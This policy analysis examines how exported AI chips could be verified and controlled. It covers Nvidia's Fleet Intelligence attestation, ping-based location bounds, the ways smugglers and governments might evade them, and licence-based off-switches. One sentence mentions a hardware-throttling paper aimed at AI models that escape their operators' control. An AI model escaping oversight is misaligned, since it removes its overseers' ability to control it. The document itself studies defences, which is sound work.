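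Suppose a neocloud declares 10,000 chips in 1,250 eight-chip servers. The verifier challenges all of them, and 9,600 respond. The 400 that don't are worth about $12 million at $30,000 each, and the verifier can't tell how many of them, if any, are in China.

The number of silent chips is weak evidence of diversion on its own. Suppose, for illustration, that honest operators typically have 3% of their chips silent at any moment. The verifier would then expect 300 silent chips. If each chip fell silent independently, the standard deviation would be about 17 chips, so 400 would be far too many to attribute to chance. But the chips in a server share a power supply and a network connection. If whole servers fall silent together, the standard deviation rises to about 48 chips, and an honest operator would reach 400 in roughly one check in forty. If a whole hall can lose power at once, 400 silent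 chips would be very weak evidence of diversion.

The pattern of unresponsive chips is more informative than their number. Unresponsive chips scattered one to a server look like faults, because smugglers usually move whole servers, or at least whole boards of eight chips. If fifty complete servers, holding 400 chips, stop responding on the same afternoon, they could have lost power or been moved. If 350 of the chips respond again within a few days, the verifier only has to ask about the other 50. If all 400 are still unresponsive a month later, the operator should be able to show them to an inspector.

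| Reason for silence | Innocent or guilty | What would help to confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| The chip failed and went back for repair | Innocent | A repair record from the maker with the same identifier |
| The server is in storage, waiting for space or power | Innocent | The chip answers when an inspector switches it on |
| The operator scrapped the machine | Innocent | The dead board, since a scrapping certificate is easy to forge |
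| A firewall blocks the connection, or the site has none | Innocent | The chip answers a nonce that an inspector brings in |
| The monitoring software or its login has failed | Innocent | Answers resume after a repair |
| The server is on its way to another country | Guilty | The declared site cannot produce it |
| The chip is running in China without a connection | Guilty | The declared site cannot produce it, and it never answers again |
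| The holder turned off the software to hide a tenant or a move | Guilty | The chip answers during a visit, but nobody can explain the gap |
| The declared server is a replica | Guilty | It cannot sign anything, even with the power on |

Some chips stop reporting because their operators followed Nvidia's instructions. *Usage*, part of the manual for Nvidia's tracking software, tells operators to unenrol a machine when they decommission it, switch it to a different monitoring service or troubleshoot a login problem. An unenrolled machine sends nothing. If regulators treated every silent chip as a violation, they would therefore accuse many honest operators.

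The 400 silent chips are an upper limit on diversion only if the responses from the other 9,600 establish their location. If the responses establish only identity, any of those chips could have responded from the wrong country. Chips that were never entered in the registry are not counted as silent, because no response is expected from them.

### Trackers in the parcel

An exported chip, whether legally shipped or smuggled, cannot report while it is in a crate because it has no power. The trackers that US authorities hid in selected server shipments, which Reuters reported in August 2025, cover this part of the journey, since a tracker with its own battery can report from a truck or a warehouse.

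A tracker, though, shows only where the packaging or server casing went. It cannot prove which chips are inside, and agents lose the trail if someone finds it or repacks the goods. Prosecutors say Company-1's logistics firm repacked the servers in unmarked boxes. Agents also have to choose a shipment in advance and get access to it, while every chip has a device identity whether or not anyone suspected the buyer. A tracker can help catch a particular smuggling ring, but BIS cannot use it to find out six months later what happened to chips that no agent was watching.

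### Fleet Intelligence, from optional to compulsory

Nvidia already runs a system that combines identity checks with an inventory of chips, called Fleet Intelligence and also marketed as GPU Health. It began as a maintenance tool, announced in December 2025 as an opt-in service that customers would install themselves to find overheating, faulty or underused GPUs. Nvidia said in the announcement that its GPUs have no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors. A little over four months earlier, China's internet regulator had summoned the company over suspicions that they did.

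Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* noted at the time that an optional tool might do little against smugglers. This understated the problem, since a smuggler had no reason to install it. Nvidia made the service generally available for free in May 2026, after trials with customers including the cloud companies Lambda and IREN.

In November 2026 the tool became part of Nvidia's export compliance. On 6 November Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relayed a Bloomberg report that computing providers in the region now had to register with Fleet Intelligence to become official Nvidia Cloud Partners. On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require the tool for all neoclouds outside the United States, so that they could verify the identity and location of their products "for BIS audits". Nvidia said the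 tool already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs and that the company would keep visiting customers' sites after shipment.

Nvidia made the announcement under pressure. Stanciuc's *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to face Congress the next day, and lawmakers wanted to know how advanced chips had reached China. The company also described its safeguards for verifying chips that week, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Says Huang Faced About 15 Hours of Congressional Questioning* (2026).

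The 100,000 enrolled GPUs are less than a quarter of the number smuggled in 2024 and 2025, by one estimate. Operators probably enrolled most of the 100,000 while the tool was optional, so these were operators who wanted the maintenance data and did not mind Nvidia seeing it. Their good behaviour is weak evidence of how operators who did not enrol behave.

### What it collects, and from which chips

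The operator installs a small program, called an agent, on each server. Nvidia's *Configuration* gives the agent's default schedule: health data every minute, an inventory every hour and an attestation every 24 hours. The health data include power use, temperature, clock speed, how busy each GPU is, memory errors and the condition of the links between chips. The inventory covers the server's hardware, driver and operating-system versions, network interfaces and a machine identifier. The agent only reads this information and cannot change how a GPU runs. Nvidia has published the agent's source code so that customers can check this.

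None of these data identify the tenant, so they do little to help enforce the remote-access rule. If thousands of GPUs are busy for weeks, someone is probably training a large model, but the figures would look the same whether the customer was in Tokyo or Beijing.

As Nvidia describes it, the attestation closely follows the four steps. The agent obtains measurements from the GPU, signed with a key certified by Nvidia, and sends them to the Remote Attestation Service. The service compares them with reference values that Nvidia recorded when it built the firmware, and returns a pass or a fail. Because the chip signs the measurements, an operator with full control of the server cannot forge a pass without the chip's key. Nvidia describes no such protection for the rest of the data, which come from software running on the operator's machine.

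Attestation works only on Nvidia's two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Nvidia's setup guide, *RPM Installation*, shows that the agent also runs on the previous generation, Hopper, but without attestation. This gap is large because Hopper includes the H100 and H200, the chips that Hsu admitted to smuggling, that fill the 2,248 servers Megaspeed's subsidiary ordered, and that China may now buy under licence. For these chips, Fleet Intelligence provides only an unverified software report of which GPU it is, so it is little help in telling licensed H200s from smuggled ones.

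Hopper GPUs can produce signed evidence when they run in Nvidia's confidential-computing mode, which protects data during processing, so the gap is not necessarily in the hardware. Fleet Intelligence, however, supports attestation only on systems that are not in that mode, even on Blackwell. A cloud company that uses the mode to give its customers the strongest privacy may therefore be unable to give Nvidia the attestation, which is another innocent reason for a missing reply.

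Support for the oldest chips is less clear. The agent's pre-installation check accepts the Ampere generation, which includes the A100s in the Florida case, but the project description Nvidia (2026) published with the source code lists only Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin as supported.

The operator can also change the interval between attestations or turn them off. This control was reasonable in a maintenance tool that belonged to the customer. A compulsory version needs somebody to notice when the attestations stop and ask why.

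### Where the location comes from

Fleet Intelligence holds two kinds of location information, which differ greatly in value. The first is a label operators use to sort their machines into "compute zones". Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)* describes these zones as groups of machines in similar places, such as a data centre, a state or a country. In newer versions, the operator's own agent supplies the zone, according to Nvidia's *Inventory*, and a machine with no zone appears as "Unassigned". The label is therefore the holder's own declaration of where the machine is.

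The other is an estimate based on timing. PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs* relays Reuters' account that the system estimates a GPU's location from the delay between it and Nvidia's servers, about as accurately as a website can guess a visitor's location from a network address. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) also mentions server telemetry and communication delays. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) gives the accuracy as about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best, citing the Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

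The best-case accuracy of twenty miles would be more than enough to distinguish Malaysia from mainland China, if real networks came close to it. But a delay helps locate a particular chip only if that chip signed the reply. For a Hopper GPU without attestation, a quick reply would show only that some computer is nearby, and an auditor would have to trust that it contains that GPU.

### What an auditor would receive

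Customers can download their inventory as a signed report intended for audits and regulators. According to Nvidia's *Reports*, anyone can check the signature with a free tool and Nvidia's public key. A successful check proves that Fleet Intelligence produced the file and that nobody, including the operator, has altered it since.

Nvidia's signature doesn't guarantee that a report is accurate or complete. If an operator labels a server "Singapore" and it is somewhere else, the signed report will contain the wrong label. The operator can also filter a report by date, zone, group of machines or tag before downloading it, and machines that never enrolled won't appear in it. An auditor who receives a valid report on 9,600 chips needs another source to know that there should be 10,000. The sales records of Nvidia and the server makers could supply that number, which is why a registry would add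 so much to the existing software.

Old records may also be missing. The version 1.1 guide gives a default retention period of 365 days, which the customer can change. Prosecutors brought the Zheng case in March 2026 over orders that began in October 2023, so by then the default setting would have deleted more than the first year of data.

Nvidia has given no start date for the November requirement and has not said what happens to a neocloud that refuses, or to one that enrols only half of its chips. It could stop selling to such a company or withhold partner status, but it has announced neither. It also has not said whether BIS will receive any data directly. Stanciuc writes that the records feed BIS audits, but Nvidia says only that the tool lets customers verify their products for such audits. Under the narrower reading, BIS sees a report only when it asks a customer for one, so it still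 has to know which customers to ask.

Many neoclouds may adopt Nvidia's tracking software because they want more chips, even without a stated penalty for refusing. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, interviewed Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a US server company with a hub in Malaysia. Rudometkin said the company would adopt the tool if promising to do so helped it get approved, but he also worried that the new US rules were "vilifying an entire region" and burdening customers who had already passed screening. For a company like this one, which wants to buy again next year, installing a free program is a trivial burden compared with losing its supply.

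### Identity against each adversary

Device identity is most effective against shell companies, because they have only paperwork to show. If daily attestation had been compulsory, the servers that Company-1 allegedly sent to China in April and May 2025 would have missed about three months of replies before the audit that August. Those missed replies would have alerted Nvidia rather than the server maker, where Liaw allegedly had the standing to get holds lifted.

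A shell company could run the chips legitimately for six months and then sell them. Attestation would date the sale to within a day or so but would not prevent it. The company would also have to pay for a real building and power until then, which costs much more than forging a lease.

The November requirement would not have covered the shell companies Hao Global and Janford Realtor, because both were American buyers and neither was a neocloud. It does cover companies like Megaspeed, but no identity check could have settled the questions about Megaspeed's owner and its tenant.

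A smuggler usually holds the chips only while they are switched off, so he doesn't have to defeat a check. He may already have been paid by the time anyone notices that the chips haven't checked in. Device identity is more useful after a seizure. Hsu's ring relabelled its GPUs with the name of an invented company, but relabelling doesn't change the key inside a chip, and an investigator who powered up a seized chip could use the key to match it to the original sale. For prosecutors, that would be better evidence than a serial-number sticker, which can be removed with a hair dryer, as the Super Micro-linked case suggests.

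The final buyer in China can evade tracking by leaving the chips disconnected. This is free and requires no skill, since Nvidia's GPUs run normally without Fleet Intelligence and the company says it cannot switch them off. The missing reports would only help identify whoever was supposed to have the chips. A Chinese company with licensed H200s, however, may want to buy more and could agree to regular checks as a condition of sale.

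A complicit importing government could forbid the software or block its traffic. Every chip in the country would then stop reporting, so a lack of reports would no longer distinguish the diverted chips. The government could also certify missing chips as scrapped, and the United States could not easily prove otherwise. The United States could still hold the whole country responsible in its next licensing decisions, but that would punish honest operators along with smugglers.

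## Timing measurements: what location verification can and cannot show

The time a chip's signed reply takes limits how far away the chip can be. At the speed of light in fibre, about 200 km per millisecond, a signal that returns to a landmark server after t milliseconds has travelled at most 200t km there and back, so:

distance from the landmark ≤ 100t km

Suppose an operator declares that a chip is in Kuala Lumpur. If a landmark in the same city gets the chip's reply in 2 ms, the chip is within 200 km of the landmark. Shenzhen is about 2,500 km away, and a chip there could not reply in under 25 ms however good its connection. Even a reply that took 18 ms would rule out practically every data centre in China, because the nearest Chinese city of any size, Sanya on Hainan, is about 1,900 km from Kuala Lumpur.

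The bound holds only if nobody has a medium faster than fibre. Radio and laser links come close to the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond, and a verifier concerned about these can use 150t instead. More chips that are where they should be will then fail the test. IAPS gives an example based on real delays between data centres, with the nearest landmark in Osaka. A chip in Tokyo has an average one-way delay of 4.665 ms, which puts it within 933 km of Osaka and therefore outside China. At the vacuum speed, the limit grows to 1,400 km, far enough to reach Shanghai, so the owner can no longer prove that the chip is outside China. A landmark in Tokyo would solve the problem here. IAPS expects such failures to happen often at the vacuum speed, perhaps in more than half of cases.

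In the same example, a Japanese company resells its chip to a buyer in Shanghai. The one-way delay rises to 24.24 ms and the circle's radius to 4,848 km. The circle covers both China and Tokyo, so the delay doesn't prove that the chip has moved. But a chip that is supposed to be in Tokyo now takes five times as long to reply as a chip in Tokyo normally does, and the owner should have to explain why.

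### Why a late reply proves so little

Internet traffic rarely takes the shortest path. IAPS describes a packet that went from Moscow to New York by way of Stockholm, Munich, Stockholm again and Helsinki, covering 11,050 km to reach a place 7,500 km away. Delays can also be out of proportion to distance. A round trip between Seoul and Shanghai averaged about 356 ms, slightly more than one between Seoul and Bratislava, even though Bratislava is about nine times as far from Seoul.

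*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) treats delay as one-sided evidence, because a chip's holder can deliberately add delay but cannot remove it. A fast reply shows that the chip is near the landmark, but a slow one could come from almost anywhere. Timing is therefore a good way for an honest owner to prove that a chip is outside China, but it does little to help an investigator find a missing chip.

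The landmark can reduce the effect of innocent delay by sending about 20 challenges and keeping the fastest reply. This is safe because congestion can only slow a reply. The verifier can also repeat the test over several days and flag only chips that keep failing.

Using several landmarks narrows the area where the chip could be. Penang and Singapore are about 600 km apart, with Kuala Lumpur roughly midway between them. If landmarks in Penang and Singapore each get the chip's reply in 4 ms, the chip is within 400 km of both, and the two circles overlap in a lens-shaped area about 200 km wide and 530 km long. Adding the circle of 200 km radius around Kuala Lumpur cuts the length to about 400 km. If the holder then delays every reply by 20 ms, each circle's radius grows by 2,000 km and the overlap reaches China. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) points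 out that a suspiciously wide area could be a warning sign.

These circles are larger than necessary because real networks are slower than 100 km per millisecond of round trip. To shrink them, IAPS proposes measuring delays between landmarks to estimate how delay relates to distance in their region, then fitting a curve that about 95% of the observed distances fall below. This gives a better estimate, but it is no longer a physical limit. If each landmark's circle wrongly excludes the true location 5% of the time, and these errors are independent, at least one of five landmarks will be wrong in 23% of tests. Because the curve is fitted to ordinary traffic, a holder can also make a chip appear closer than it is by leasing a faster private line, which IAPS estimates would cost very roughly $8,000 to $117,000 a month for 100 km. The physical limit for fibre does not have this weakness, so it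 is the better basis for accusing or clearing a holder. The calibrated estimate can be used to decide which chips to look at.

### Why the chip has to sign

If ordinary software on the server could answer the challenges, an operator could send the chips to Shenzhen and leave a cheap computer in Kuala Lumpur to reply for them. If only the chip can sign the answers, that computer has to forward each challenge to Shenzhen and wait for the reply, which adds at least 25 ms.

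A GPU usually cannot run the network exchange itself, so the server's CPU does it. IAPS says the CPU should only relay messages that the GPU has signed, and should not be able to copy the GPU's credentials or use them from elsewhere. Each millisecond the two processors take to produce the reply also adds 100 km to the distance the verifier calculates. The verifier could subtract a known signing time, but would then have to be sure the holder can't make the chip sign faster.

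A copied key defeats this check. Tee and Happel propose using hardware fingerprints instead of keys, but these do not yet solve the problem. In their test on 24 H200s, a single run identified the right chip 98.8% of the time, but each run took about 2.9 seconds. If the running time varied by 1%, the uncertainty would be 29 ms, or 2,900 km, which is more than the distance from Kuala Lumpur to Shenzhen. Tee and Happel recognise that an inconsistent running time could hide a chip's move, and say that the method needs tests on many more chips, over longer periods and at different temperatures.

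The landmarks have to be trustworthy too, because they do the timing. *BFT-PoLoc* (Sheng, Sevani, Tyagi and colleagues, 2024) combines signed pings with a location calculation that tolerates a fraction of dishonest landmarks. Such a method also helps with accidental errors. One of the 169 measurement probes that Alpay and Alpay used reported a reply too fast to be physically possible from its registered location, probably because the registration was wrong. They discarded that probe because it disagreed with the other 168.

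### Measured accuracy

IAPS relies mainly on two studies of internet hosts for its claim that timing can identify the right country. In Europe, Katharina Kohls and Claudia Diaz achieved a median error under 100 km with 80 landmarks drawn from a network of 3,500 nodes. Sheng and colleagues achieved similar precision in the United States with 450 landmarks. A median error of 100 km means half of the estimates were off by more than that. Both regions have dense networks, and IAPS says accuracy in other permitted countries still needs testing. Verifying location may be harder in Malaysia and Vietnam, where it matters most.

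The 2026 figure from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), about 20 miles (32 km) at best, is considerably tighter. A 32 km radius requires a reply within 0.32 ms, which would take a landmark in or very near the same city, an almost direct connection and hardly any processing time. Some data centres could meet these conditions, but a rule that assumed them everywhere would produce many false alarms.

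Alpay and Alpay tested rented Nvidia chips in June 2026. Using 168 public probes, they placed the host of a Blackwell-generation B200 within 44 km of its claimed data centre. The nearest probe got a reply in 0.79 ms, which means the host was within 79 km of that probe. For an older V100, 167 landmarks gave an accuracy of 270 km, because the nearest reliable landmark was farther away. In another test, on a machine in Sofia, they timed replies to 30 fixed landmarks. The tightest circle had a radius of 3,168 km, which was small enough to rule out Singapore and Tokyo as the machine's location but not Reykjavik.

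The B200 result is encouraging, but the probes timed replies from an open network port on the server, and the GPU did not sign them. Alpay and Alpay also recorded a hardware fingerprint of each GPU, which helps to detect a swapped chip but does not time a response from the chip. The 44 km figure therefore measures how well timing can locate a cooperative, well-connected server, and signed replies from its GPU could be slower.

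At least one demonstration has used authenticated replies from H100s. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that its landmarks were servers from Google Cloud Run, a commercial hosting service, so they needed no special buildings or equipment. Transformer does not name who ran the demonstration or give its accuracy, and Avellar calls the prototype rudimentary. Nvidia's version is the timing estimate in Fleet Intelligence, which the company demonstrated privately for some months before its release, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Builds Location Verification Tech That Could Help Fight Chip Smuggling*. Nobody outside the company has published a test of how often it identifies the correct country.

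### Borders

Whether these accuracies are good enough depends on how far the declared site is from the place the verifier wants to rule out. The table assumes a landmark in the declared city and uses the speed of light in fibre. The distances are approximate.

| Declared city | Place to rule out | Distance | Slowest reply that rules it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuala Lumpur | Shenzhen | 2,500 km | 25 ms |
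| Seoul | Qingdao | 600 km | 6 ms |
| Hanoi | Nanning | 320 km | 3.2 ms |
| Hanoi | The Chinese border | 140 km | 1.4 ms |
| Gdansk | Kaliningrad | 100 km | 1 ms |
| Singapore | Johor Bahru | 20 km | 0.2 ms |

Timing measurements can't reliably distinguish a chip in Singapore from one in Johor, the Malaysian state just across the strait. Even CSET's best case leaves a circle that covers both. This hardly matters for keeping chips out of China, because both places are around 2,000 km from the nearest sizable Chinese city. But a chip could cross the strait without any noticeable change in its delay, so anyone checking a registry or compliance with Malaysia's permit rule would need an inspector to confirm the chip's location in person.

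Northern Vietnam is harder because a mistake there could hide a move to China. A typical error of 100 km covers most of the distance from Hanoi to the border. If a chip registered in Hanoi replies in 5 ms, it could be anywhere within 500 km, which rules out Guangzhou and Shenzhen but not Nanning. A slow reply may well come from a chip that hasn't moved, since IAPS notes that providers in countries with less developed networks sometimes route domestic traffic through other countries. It suggests placing landmarks more densely near borders and connecting directly to the internet providers that chip owners use. Authenticated satellite signals could also help at such sites, if owners agreed to install antennas. Testing the connection before shipping any chips would be sensible, so that the operator can't later blame the local network for every slow reply.

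Estimates of the number of landmarks needed worldwide vary with the task. IAPS first estimated that several dozen would be enough to show that chips are outside restricted countries. Transformer gives a later IAPS estimate of 100 to 500, and AI Frontiers cites research that found good accuracy worldwide with fewer than 500. Most of North America, South America and Africa is so far from China that a few landmarks on each continent would be enough, but Seoul, Taipei and Hanoi, which are closer, each need at least one.

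### How the other methods compare

Feldgoise and two CSET colleagues, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, compared timing with other ways of checking location. Feldgoise told Tavenner that they required an effective method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Roughly, this means that someone other than the chip's holder can confirm the result, the result is precise enough to reveal a violation, a cheating holder can't easily fake it, and the verifier can repeat the check later. In their assessment, only physical inspections and ping-based verification currently meet all four criteria. Every other method they considered falls short on security, and some also fall short on verifiability or accuracy.

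Satellite signals are easy to fake and often do not get through the walls of a data centre. An antenna on the roof would solve the reception problem, but it would show only where the antenna is, so the verifier would still have to know that the chips were underneath it.

Topology-based methods infer a device's location from network information, such as its internet address or nearby wifi routers and phone masts. They can be accurate to 50–500 metres in cities. But these networks weren't designed to stop a device from reporting a false location, and IAPS cites a researcher who defeated one such method for less than $120.

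Video inspections are cheaper than visits, and Avellar suggests several ways to make the video harder to fake. The camera could carry its own identity certificate, and the auditor could give staff unpredictable instructions, such as opening a particular rack or holding up a code. However, an operator could now replace the live feed with AI-generated video. Avellar rates video as moderately effective and recommends it mainly as a follow-up to other checks.

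CSET rejects mail-in inspections on security grounds, but Avellar rates their effectiveness as high, in a version where BIS picks serial numbers at random and the owner has 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a US embassy or similar office. Owners already remove faulty chips, and one study of 1,056 A100s and H100s found that about 0.45% needed replacing each year. If 400 of an operator's 10,000 chips are missing, a random request for 50 chips has an 87% chance of including at least one of them. However, a parcel could be sent from the wrong country, and serial-number stickers can be moved to other chips, as the Super Micro-linked case suggests. The embassy could detect swapped stickers by powering up the chip and checking its signature. The parcel's origin is harder to prove, so CSET's scepticism seems reasonable for sites close to China and perhaps too strict for the rest.

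Inventory tools depend on what the operator declares, as with the zone labels in Fleet Intelligence, so they cannot contradict a holder who lies.

Physical inspections meet CSET's criteria only if the inspector does more than read stickers. Avellar recommends checking that the machines work and running a cryptographic test on a powered-on chip as confirmation. Of CSET's two approved methods, only inspection works at a site with no outside connection. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, says the bill would allow periodic on-site audits for this reason.

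### Is it feasible?

The Chip Security Act would require location verification for exported AI chips without prescribing one technique. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the draft's options as facility inspections, statements by the company (attestations) and ping-based signals. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill unanimously in March 2026. That month the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

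Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois who co-sponsored the bill, has given a very different account of what Nvidia thinks. In an interview with MIT Technology Review, relayed in Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026), he said that when technical safeguards came up in private, Nvidia's representatives reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this", but never put anything in writing. Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm this. The account therefore depends on one of the bill's co-sponsors, though Nvidia's public actions since December 2025 make it easy to believe.

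Using network delay to estimate location isn't very new, since researchers were already locating internet hosts this way in 2004. Applying it to AI chips is newer, but rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* notes that by 2025 BIS had named delay-based verification as a possible condition for some data-centre authorisations. The industry's claim that the method is untested is partly fair. There have been demonstrations and good measurements of ordinary servers, but no published trial has timed signed replies from thousands of GPUs across Southeast Asia and counted the false alarms. Such a trial would cost little compared with the value of the trade it would help to police, and Nvidia could run one sooner than anyone else because it has enrolled GPUs.

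Of the three objections, "potentially infeasible" is the weakest as a description of the basic technique, because Nvidia says it has built a version and will require overseas neoclouds to use it. The objection is stronger when applied to the deadline. The bill gives companies 180 days after enactment, but critics argue, according to Transformer, that major changes to a chip's architecture take two to three years. James Petrie, a compute security specialist at the Future of Life Institute, answers that Nvidia's chips already contain the necessary key, so the company would only need to update their firmware. One IAPS estimate is that the work could take as little as six months, while *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates the method highly feasible but allows two to four years. Petrie's answer is persuasive for chips that can already sign their replies.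 If lawmakers also want chips that can resist a national laboratory, that requires new hardware, and six months is not realistic.

In July 2025, the Semiconductor Industry Association and other trade groups asked for a full review of technical feasibility before any mandate. Such a review could determine the false-alarm rate and how to treat sites with no outside connection. When MIT Technology Review asked Nvidia in October 2026 whether Fleet Intelligence could help prevent smuggling, the company replied that governments and the media had found only insignificant diversion. This argument concerns the need for tracking and has no bearing on whether tracking would work.

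Tech Policy Press's *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage and a Risk* argues that a chip's location means little unless the verifier also knows who is using it. That is true of remote rental, which needs other controls, but it is a poor reason to give up on location verification against the physical smuggling that prosecutors describe in the Super Micro-linked, Houston and Florida cases.

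### Timing against each adversary

Timing measurements work best against shell companies. The servers that Company-1 allegedly sent to China would have had to either reply too late to rule out China or stop replying. Either result would have been a reason to send an inspector with a fresh challenge. A shell company might respond by declaring a site close to the Chinese border, where a slow reply is easier to excuse. BIS could discourage this by refusing to license large shipments to sites where no landmark can get a reply fast enough to rule out China.

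Timing measurements can't be used to track a switched-off chip across a border, but they do affect what smugglers can sell. A chip taken to Shenzhen can't keep passing its location checks, so smugglers can sell it there only to buyers who don't need it to pass, and it will soon be flagged as missing.

The final buyer in China can't defeat the distance bound with better engineers or a better network. To evade the check, it has to leave the chip offline, copy the key from the chip, or compromise enough of the landmark servers. Licensed H200s pose a separate problem, because checking that one is still in Shanghai and has not moved to Shenzhen would probably require landmarks inside China, where IAPS warns that the authorities could gain access to them.

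A complicit importing government could seize a landmark as well as block chips' traffic. In much of Southeast Asia, the verifier can avoid seizure by putting landmarks in a neighbouring country. A chip in Kuala Lumpur could reply to Singapore in as little as 3 ms over a direct line, and any reply within about 19 ms would rule out Sanya and everything beyond it. The Malaysian authorities would have no access to the landmark, and if they delayed replies, they would only stop the country's honest operators from proving where their chips are. This does not work for Hanoi, because a landmark outside Vietnam would be too far away to distinguish the city from the Chinese side of the border.

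## Design studies: operating licences that stop a diverted chip from running

A location check can reveal that a chip has left Kuala Lumpur, but the chip keeps working for whoever has it. If the chip needed an operating licence to run, the authorities could disable it without finding it, by not renewing the licence. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) calls this a "deadman's switch". Sending an "off" signal would fail if the chip were shielded, offline and in an unknown location.

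### How the chip counts and renews

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, gives the simplest complete design. A regulator signs licences with a private key, and the chip's firmware contains the matching public key. Each licence is a small file containing the ID of one chip, a number for the licence itself, and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a processor's work. Petrie's example allows 10^15 cycles, which would last a current GPU about a week. The chip then goes through four steps:

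1. When it starts up, it checks that its firmware is genuine and looks in its memory for an unused licence.
2. It checks that the regulator signed the licence, that the licence names this chip, and that the licence number is higher than any it has used before.
3. If so, it permanently records the number and adds the allowance to a counter.
4. The counter falls with every clock cycle. At zero the chip halts and looks for another licence, and if there is none, it does no more computing until the owner supplies one.

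The chip ID prevents an owner from running thousands of chips on one licence, and the rising licence number prevents the same chip from using a licence twice. The record of used numbers has to survive a loss of power, and the owner must not be able to change it. Petrie suggests storing it in permanent fuses, but a chip may have only tens or hundreds of these to spare. At one fuse per licence, five years of 90-day licences would use about 20 fuses, and five years of daily licences more than 1,800. Alternatively, the chip can generate a random number each time it starts and accept only a licence signed for that number, so it needs no record of old licences.

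In a connected data centre, software can request and install licences automatically. The operator of a site with no outside connection can email the regulator a list of chip IDs and carry the licences in, which is why researchers call the scheme "offline licensing". If the chips use random numbers, someone must first take those numbers from the site to the regulator. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) also describes chips that "check in" either digitally or through people.

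A licence can also limit something other than clock cycles. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists the candidates from RAND's 2024 study of hardware-enabled governance, which include calendar time, energy, arithmetic operations and data moved to memory. Petrie chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and they closely track running time. But a cycle-based licence doesn't run down while the chip is switched off, for example during shipping. A licence with an expiry date would still run out, but the chip would need a trusted clock with its own power supply.

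### Stopping or slowing

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that in RAND's scheme, a chip without a valid licence slows to 1% of its normal performance rather than stopping completely. A diverted cluster of 10,000 chips would do the work of 100 licensed ones.

*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, 2026) tested milder ways of slowing a chip in a simulation of an Nvidia A100. The paper is about AI models that escape their operators' control, but the same circuits could enforce an operating licence. Cutting the chip's shared cache (its fast on-chip memory) to an eighth of its size slowed the processing of a prompt by up to 80% but hardly affected the writing of the answer. Increasing the cache's response time eightfold slowed the writing of the answer but hardly affected the processing of the prompt. An effective throttle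 would therefore need both changes. The simulations did not cover training a model.

An 80% cut is too small to deter smuggling. Those 10,000 diverted chips would still do the work of 2,000, and a buyer who couldn't get chips any other way might well pay for that. Partial slowing is more useful as a warning to an honest owner, who could lose half a chip's speed for two weeks before losing nearly all of it.

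RAND also proposed a "fixed set", in which chips exchange data at full speed only with an approved group of other chips. This requires no renewals, but the chips would keep working if smugglers moved the whole set together. Ansari rates on-chip versions as speculative, partly because developers are learning to train models over slower connections.

### Designs and working parts

Petrie's 2024 design is the quickest to introduce because it needs only new firmware. It assumes that the chip blocks altered firmware and rollbacks to older versions, and has some memory that the owner can't rewrite. Nvidia's product description suggests that the H100 meets these conditions, although it doesn't include how much of that memory is free. Petrie estimated three months for a proof of concept, six for a sturdier version and a year to deploy it.

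Owners of chips already in use would have to install the update. Petrie suggests making installation a condition of buying more chips or keeping the warranty. Neither condition would persuade someone holding a smuggled chip, so no licence is likely to stop the several hundred thousand chips that may already have reached China.

CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) proposes a dedicated security module that blocks the chip unless its firmware is current and its operating licence is valid. The operating licence would follow the terms of the export licence. CNAS recommends starting with firmware on exports to places with a high risk of diversion, then adding tamper evidence backed by occasional inspections, and later full tamper protection. It estimates that the hardware work would take leading firms 18 months to four years. Ansari adds about four years for enough of the new chips to come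 into use.

Petrie's 2025 design scatters thousands of small security blocks across the chip so that an attacker can't concentrate on a single lock. Each block controls an essential piece of logic and needs its own licence. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. At 40,000 transistors per block, 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of an H100. Ansari doubts that 40,000 is enough once designers add defences against physical attack, but even ten times as many transistors per block would take up only about 5%.

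A fourth design, FlexHEG, again puts the control in one place. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes it as a "guarantee processor" on the device that can make checkable claims about what the chip has done and will do, and could also enforce licences. One protected enclosure is easier to harden than thousands of exposed blocks, but Ansari notes that the enclosure is a single point of failure, and that nobody has published how much passing all of the chip's traffic through it reduces performance.

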